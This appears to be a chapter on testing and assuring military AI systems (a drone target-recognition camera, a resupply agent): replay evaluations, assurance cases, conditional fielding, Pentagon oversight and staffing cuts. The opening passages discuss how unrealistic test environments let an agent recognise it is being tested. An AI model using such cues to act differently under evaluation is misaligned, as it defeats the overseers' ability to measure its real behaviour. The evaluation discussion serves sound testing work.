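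A test doesn't have to be perfectly realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a suspicious task from a suspicious environment. A test task that looks artificial can still represent field behaviour if a genuine staff task would look just as artificial to the agent. A fake database that always answers instantly is a worse problem, because the real database doesn't and the agent could use that difference to recognise the test.

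Replaying real work avoids many of these signs. Williams and colleagues cut real conversations off at a certain point and had a new model write the next reply. The model took these replays for tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a conventional set of difficult prompts. The replays were about as accurate overall at predicting the rates themselves as assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. In the worst case, they predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2.

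The largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real software. This problem is greater for agents because they depend on the state of many outside systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. In side-by-side comparisons, its imitations passed for real 11.6 per cent of the time when it had little information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had the original records, the matching program files and examples of past responses. The second figure is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A brigade could replay last month's resupply requests in the same way if it had saved daily copies of the fuel and road databases.

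## From test results to a decision to field

Tests of the drone camera produce several reports, which an official uses to decide whether to field the camera, send it back or drop it. The procedure is well established for conventional equipment. Evaluators compare the results in each category with thresholds from a requirements document and report whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable. Safety engineers list the remaining hazards, and the authority responsible under MIL-STD-882E accepts or refuses the risk. The official can still field a system that missed a threshold if troops need it badly enough, but the reports show which threshold it missed.

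### Where separate findings stop adding up

Staff officers usually set the thresholds years before the tests. For a radio, engineers can calculate roughly what range a given power and antenna will allow, and warn the officers if a threshold is impossible. For the camera, nobody knows what is achievable until developers have collected images and trained a model. If the officers guess too high, they may reject a useful system. For example, a requirement for human-level recognition would have ruled out Maven.

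The camera's effectiveness criterion, a gain of at least 15 percentage points in the share of vehicles the team reports, avoids part of this problem because it measures how well the team performs its mission rather than how well the model performs. But the 15-point threshold was still a guess, and the trial showed a gain of 13. The programme should keep the criterion unchanged, record that the camera missed it, and let the official decide whether a 13-point gain is worth having. Programmes that expect this problem can set provisional thresholds and finalise them after early developmental tests, before the operational trial begins.

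A one-word finding such as "effective" also leaves out too much. The model makes far more errors over snow, so commanders in a desert and in Norway need different findings about the same camera.

The hardest problem is a change that helps in one category and hurts in another. Suppose testers measure version 4's effectiveness in spring. Developers then retrain the model on painted vehicles, and security testers receive version 5.

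| | Version 4 | Version 5 | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in vehicles the team reports | 16 points | 13 points | At least 15 |
| Recall lost to painted patterns | 14 points | 8 points | At most 10 |

The effectiveness testers pass version 4 of the camera and the security testers pass version 5. Both reports are correct, but no version meets both criteria. Conventional equipment involves trade-offs too, but engineers can calculate how much extra armour will slow a vehicle, while testers have to measure the side effects of retraining. Every finding that supports the decision should therefore apply to the same parameter file.

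Passing several tests supports a decision to field less strongly than it appears to. An official who is 90 per cent sure of each of four claims should be only 66 per cent sure that all four are true if the claims are independent, and possibly as little as 60 per cent sure if they aren't.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case explains why the evidence justifies the decision to field a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The top-level claim in this framework is that the system, when used as planned, will do its job throughout its service life without creating unacceptable risks.

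Engineers break a claim that broad into smaller ones they can test. Under *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital model of UK airspace, they also record how they group the claims, the assumptions behind them and the reasons for each choice.

The link between evidence and a claim needs its own support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that has successfully tested an emergency procedure for taking down a dangerous system. The test supports the claim only if a side-claim, that the testing represents real-world conditions, is also true. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim or a link might be false.

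A small case for version 5 of the camera might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Side-claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team reports at least 15 points more vehicles with the camera | 61 per cent with it, 48 per cent without | The trial patrols resembled real ones | Fails by 2 points |
| The team reports at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military | No such report among 299 civilian vehicles | The 299 resembled traffic where the unit will fly | Unsupported |
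| Painted patterns lower recall by at most 10 points | A drop of 8 points on 500 vehicles | The attack team was as capable as the enemy | Holds until attackers improve |
| The unit will notice if the camera gets worse | Staff completed two labelled checks during the trial | The unit will have those staff in the field | Holds if the staff are there |

The effectiveness claim fails because the measured result is too low, which any test report would have shown. The safety claim fails even though the camera passed the test. A reviewer who checks the 299 test vehicles will find only 12 buses, but the unit will fly over a town full of them. Twelve trials without an error rule out only error rates above 22 per cent, so the test provides very little evidence about the vehicles that matter most.

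To repair the safety claim, the programme can test another 287 buses, restrict the claim to places without bus routes, or have a second person confirm every report of a large vehicle. The last option also needs evidence, because the second person may accept the flag just as the first did.

### When the case becomes paperwork

A serious weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

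A learned component makes this easier to repeat, because its developers can nearly always find another favourable score to add. To discover the shortage of buses, someone had to ask what was missing and have access to the data as well as the document. More evidence for the claims in the table would not have revealed it.

Programmes can reduce the danger by giving the review to people who gain nothing from approval and by having the authors write down before the trial which results would defeat each claim. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores whether language models can help. Its instructions tell the model to check how fully the arguments cover the conclusion, how directly each element supports the main goal, and how easily a change would break the case, and then to look for defeaters. Such a reviewer could find a claim with no evidence attached, but it would need the test data to discover the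 12 buses.

A programme can also check whether its reviews have changed any design, restriction or decision. If none has changed in a year of reviews, the case is probably just a formality.

### An American proposal and a British directive

Kapusta and colleagues, who include staff of the Pentagon's AI office, propose three phases of assurance. A programme prepares by writing its claims and a plan, establishes assurance through repeated tests and improvements, and maintains that assurance after fielding through monitoring and reassessment. It reuses existing safety, cyber and performance reports where it can. The proposal is meant to catch faults that cross between specialist offices, such as an altered image that causes an unsafe manoeuvre, which could be missed if each office passed only its own part.

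The proposal lets each programme set its own pass marks, methods and roles, and has it repeat the second phase until someone accepts the case. Repeating the phase makes sense if developers fix faults between rounds. But if a bad system has a 5 per cent chance of passing each round by luck, and the fixes achieve nothing, its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 23 per cent. The case should therefore record every failed round.

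Britain's Ministry of Defence has a directive in force, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The word "must" in it marks a compulsory action. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, so there is a named person to ask. The ministry does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does.

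The directive also fits into an established system of safety cases. According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, programmes must include AI-specific risks in their wider safety cases, and suppliers must provide assurance about matters such as where their data came from. Ministry of Defence (2026) safety policy ties safety case reports to the points where officials approve a project.

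In practice the difference is smaller. The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells organisations that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (2025), has met the same technical obstacle as the Americans. It warns that some AI risks are hard to quantify in a safety case, and that it can't yet prescribe a solution except through the system's architecture. For the learned autopilot, that would mean something like the monitor and backup.

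A programme could use both the British approach, which is better at specifying who must act, and the American proposal, which is better at combining effectiveness and risk in one argument.

### Fielding with conditions

An official who has the case for version 5 can approve the version, reject it, or accept it with conditions. Conditional acceptance lets a unit use the camera within limits, but every condition gives the unit more work.

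| Condition | For the camera | What users have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted operating envelope | Daylight, no snow, no towns | Recognise the limits and switch the flags off outside them |
| Staged fielding | One company for three months, then a brigade | Log every flight and report every fault |
| Expiry date | Approval ends on 30 November unless testers renew it | Stay practised with ordinary video |
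| Withdrawal trigger | Recall below a set level on a labelled sample | Label the images and act on the result |

Software can enforce some limits, for example by turning off the flags in areas mapped as towns. A limit on snow cover offers weaker protection because the crew has to judge whether there is too much snow.

Staged fielding limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. Suppose the camera has a serious fault that appears on one flight in 200. In a first stage of 600 flights, the fault would appear about three times on average, with a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. If the army fielded the camera everywhere and flew 600 times a day, the fault would appear about three times every day until someone recognised the pattern. The benefit of staging depends on crews reporting faults, including those that make them look careless.

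Retest triggers work only for changes that somebody has noticed. An expiry date on the approval protects against unnoticed changes, such as a gradual shift in the vehicles the enemy uses. A unit in combat will be reluctant to give up a useful camera because its approval has expired, so the approval should state who may extend it, for how long, and to whom they must report the extension.

Withdrawal triggers need a rule for false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a camera whose performance has not dropped has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a fresh sample to confirm each alarm cuts that to about 3 per cent, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real drop in performance in a given month, for example from 80 to 64 per cent.

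The government also has to be able to withdraw a model itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A programme therefore can't rely on a vendor to withdraw a faulty model on its own initiative. It needs its own trigger for withdrawal and its own copy of the previous version.

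For version 5, the official could reasonably give the camera to one company for the months without snow, with the flags turned off over towns, while testers collect the missing evidence on buses. The official would have to openly accept the 13-point gain even though it misses the criterion.

### Equitable, traceable, governable

The Pentagon also has criteria that lie partly outside the old test categories. In February 2020 it adopted the principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testers are familiar with reliability, and responsibility is mainly about people's judgement and accountability, but equitability, traceability and governability need new metrics.

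"Equitable" means that developers take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. For the camera, testers could compare errors across groups of civilians whose vehicles differ. Suppose 5 per cent of civilian vehicles are old army trucks that farmers bought second-hand. If the team reports 16 per cent of these trucks as military and 0.2 per cent of other civilian vehicles, the overall rate is 0.99 per cent. The camera meets the 1 per cent limit but puts those farmers in far more danger than other civilians. The limit should therefore apply to each group.

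"Traceable" means the right people can understand and audit how the system was built and how it works. Testers could pick 20 past flags at random and ask someone outside the developer's team to find the model version, settings and training data behind each one. The metric would be the share of flags that person can trace within a day.

"Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Testers can measure how long a crew takes to notice a fault and how long an order to disable the model takes to reach every aircraft.

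GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon is implementing these principles under its "Responsible AI" programme. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI uses as of February 2026. GAO surveyed ten military services and agencies about one use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said no requirement for their system matched the programme's tenets, and four had not identified operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three didn't know whether anyone would.

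Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common these gaps are, but even three "don't knows" about monitoring matter, because expiry dates and withdrawal triggers are useless without it. Traceability is also a problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force told GAO that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics.

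Central management was also weak. GAO found that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The responsible office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were unfinished in April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing. However, nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

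The meaning of "Responsible AI" has shifted. Under that heading in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) demanded models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. It also made "objectivity" a main criterion for buying models. The passage concerns vendors' restrictions, not testers', and does not stop an official from limiting the camera to snow-free fields.

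### Who decides, and with what help

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any test or other requirement that isn't set by law. Federal law requires operational and live-fire testing of major weapons, but the rule that testers keep an independent test dataset comes from a departmental manual, so the board could presumably waive it.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs the board and oversees developmental testing and, since August 2025, the Pentagon's AI office. One person is therefore responsible for fielding AI quickly, for the early tests that might delay it, and for the waivers.

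On 13 November 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the office's job as putting AI tools in troops' hands "at speed and scale". The office also supports Maven and a data platform. Existing programmes continue, and the new term does not by itself change any regulation.

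It has become harder to see who is accountable there. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website now lists only two leaders, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An assurance case needs a named person to accept it, and soldiers need to know whom to tell when the system fails.

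DOT&E, the independent check on these decisions, has shrunk. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. Military Times reports that staffing had partly recovered to 45 by September 2025. The cuts abolished a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, while new cyber and space units recovered faster than most.

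From January to June 2026, GAO audited the effects of the cuts, and it published its report on 30 June. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes that left the list had finished testing or been cancelled, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. Even with fewer programmes, the number per authorised post rose from about two to nearly four. The office's staff told GAO that they had received programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had grown.

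The audit found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with hidden faults, but it did not find a case where this had happened. Such a fault would be hard to find, though, with fewer people looking. Oversight is thinnest on the fast-track route that many new systems take. In February 2026, the office's list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) called the reorganisation "costly and reckless" and complained that the department had given no analysis to justify it.

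### Thirty days to field a model

The January strategy directs the AI office to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline to the June presidential memorandum, but its public text contains no such deadline. They criticise the memorandum for not putting an office in charge of assurance or funding it. This criticism is largely fair, although President Trump gave the Secretary of War and the intelligence director 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds one, and an update within 90 days to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

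There is a good case for speed. A unit that waits for tests keeps using an older model, which may be worse, and the enemy won't wait. The strategy concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Developers also learn things from field use that they won't learn in a laboratory. Hegseth argued, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he counts barriers in testing among those operational risks.

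Some of the delay comes from how testing is organised, not from its rigour. GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies for most major purchases did not reflect leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback throughout. DOT&E wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing so that each can reuse the others' data.

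Advocates of more testing argue that an untested model can also cause delays. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers but warn that operators will bypass a model if nobody has established where it fails. They point out that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

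A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a new camera model would help a unit find ten more vehicles a week, but has a probability *q* of a hidden fault that would cost 200 vehicles before crews noticed it. A full test takes six weeks and finds any such fault. A short test takes one week and finds four faults in five. The expected losses are:

| Choice | Vehicles lost | If *q* is 2% | If *q* is 20% |
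|---|---|---|---|
| Field at once | 200*q* | 4 | 40 |
| Short test | 10 + 40*q* | 11 | 18 |
| Full test | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Fielding at once is best if *q* is below about 6 per cent, and the short test is best above that. The full test is never the best choice with these figures, which supports the advocates of speed. But nobody knows *q* for a new model without a record of earlier ones, and collecting that record takes testing. The calculation also counts only missed vehicles, so if the fault could lead to a strike on a bus, a six-week delay may be justified.

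A short test is possible only if testers have the scenarios, graders and tools ready before the model arrives. If the eight vendors each release a model every two months, there will be 48 to test each year. Testing the resupply agent with each model on 200 scenarios would take 300 hours if three planners each spent half an hour on every plan. That adds up to 14,400 hours a year, or full-time work for about eight people. Other tasks would need their own teams, but a team of eight is small compared with the three million people the Pentagon intends to give these models to.
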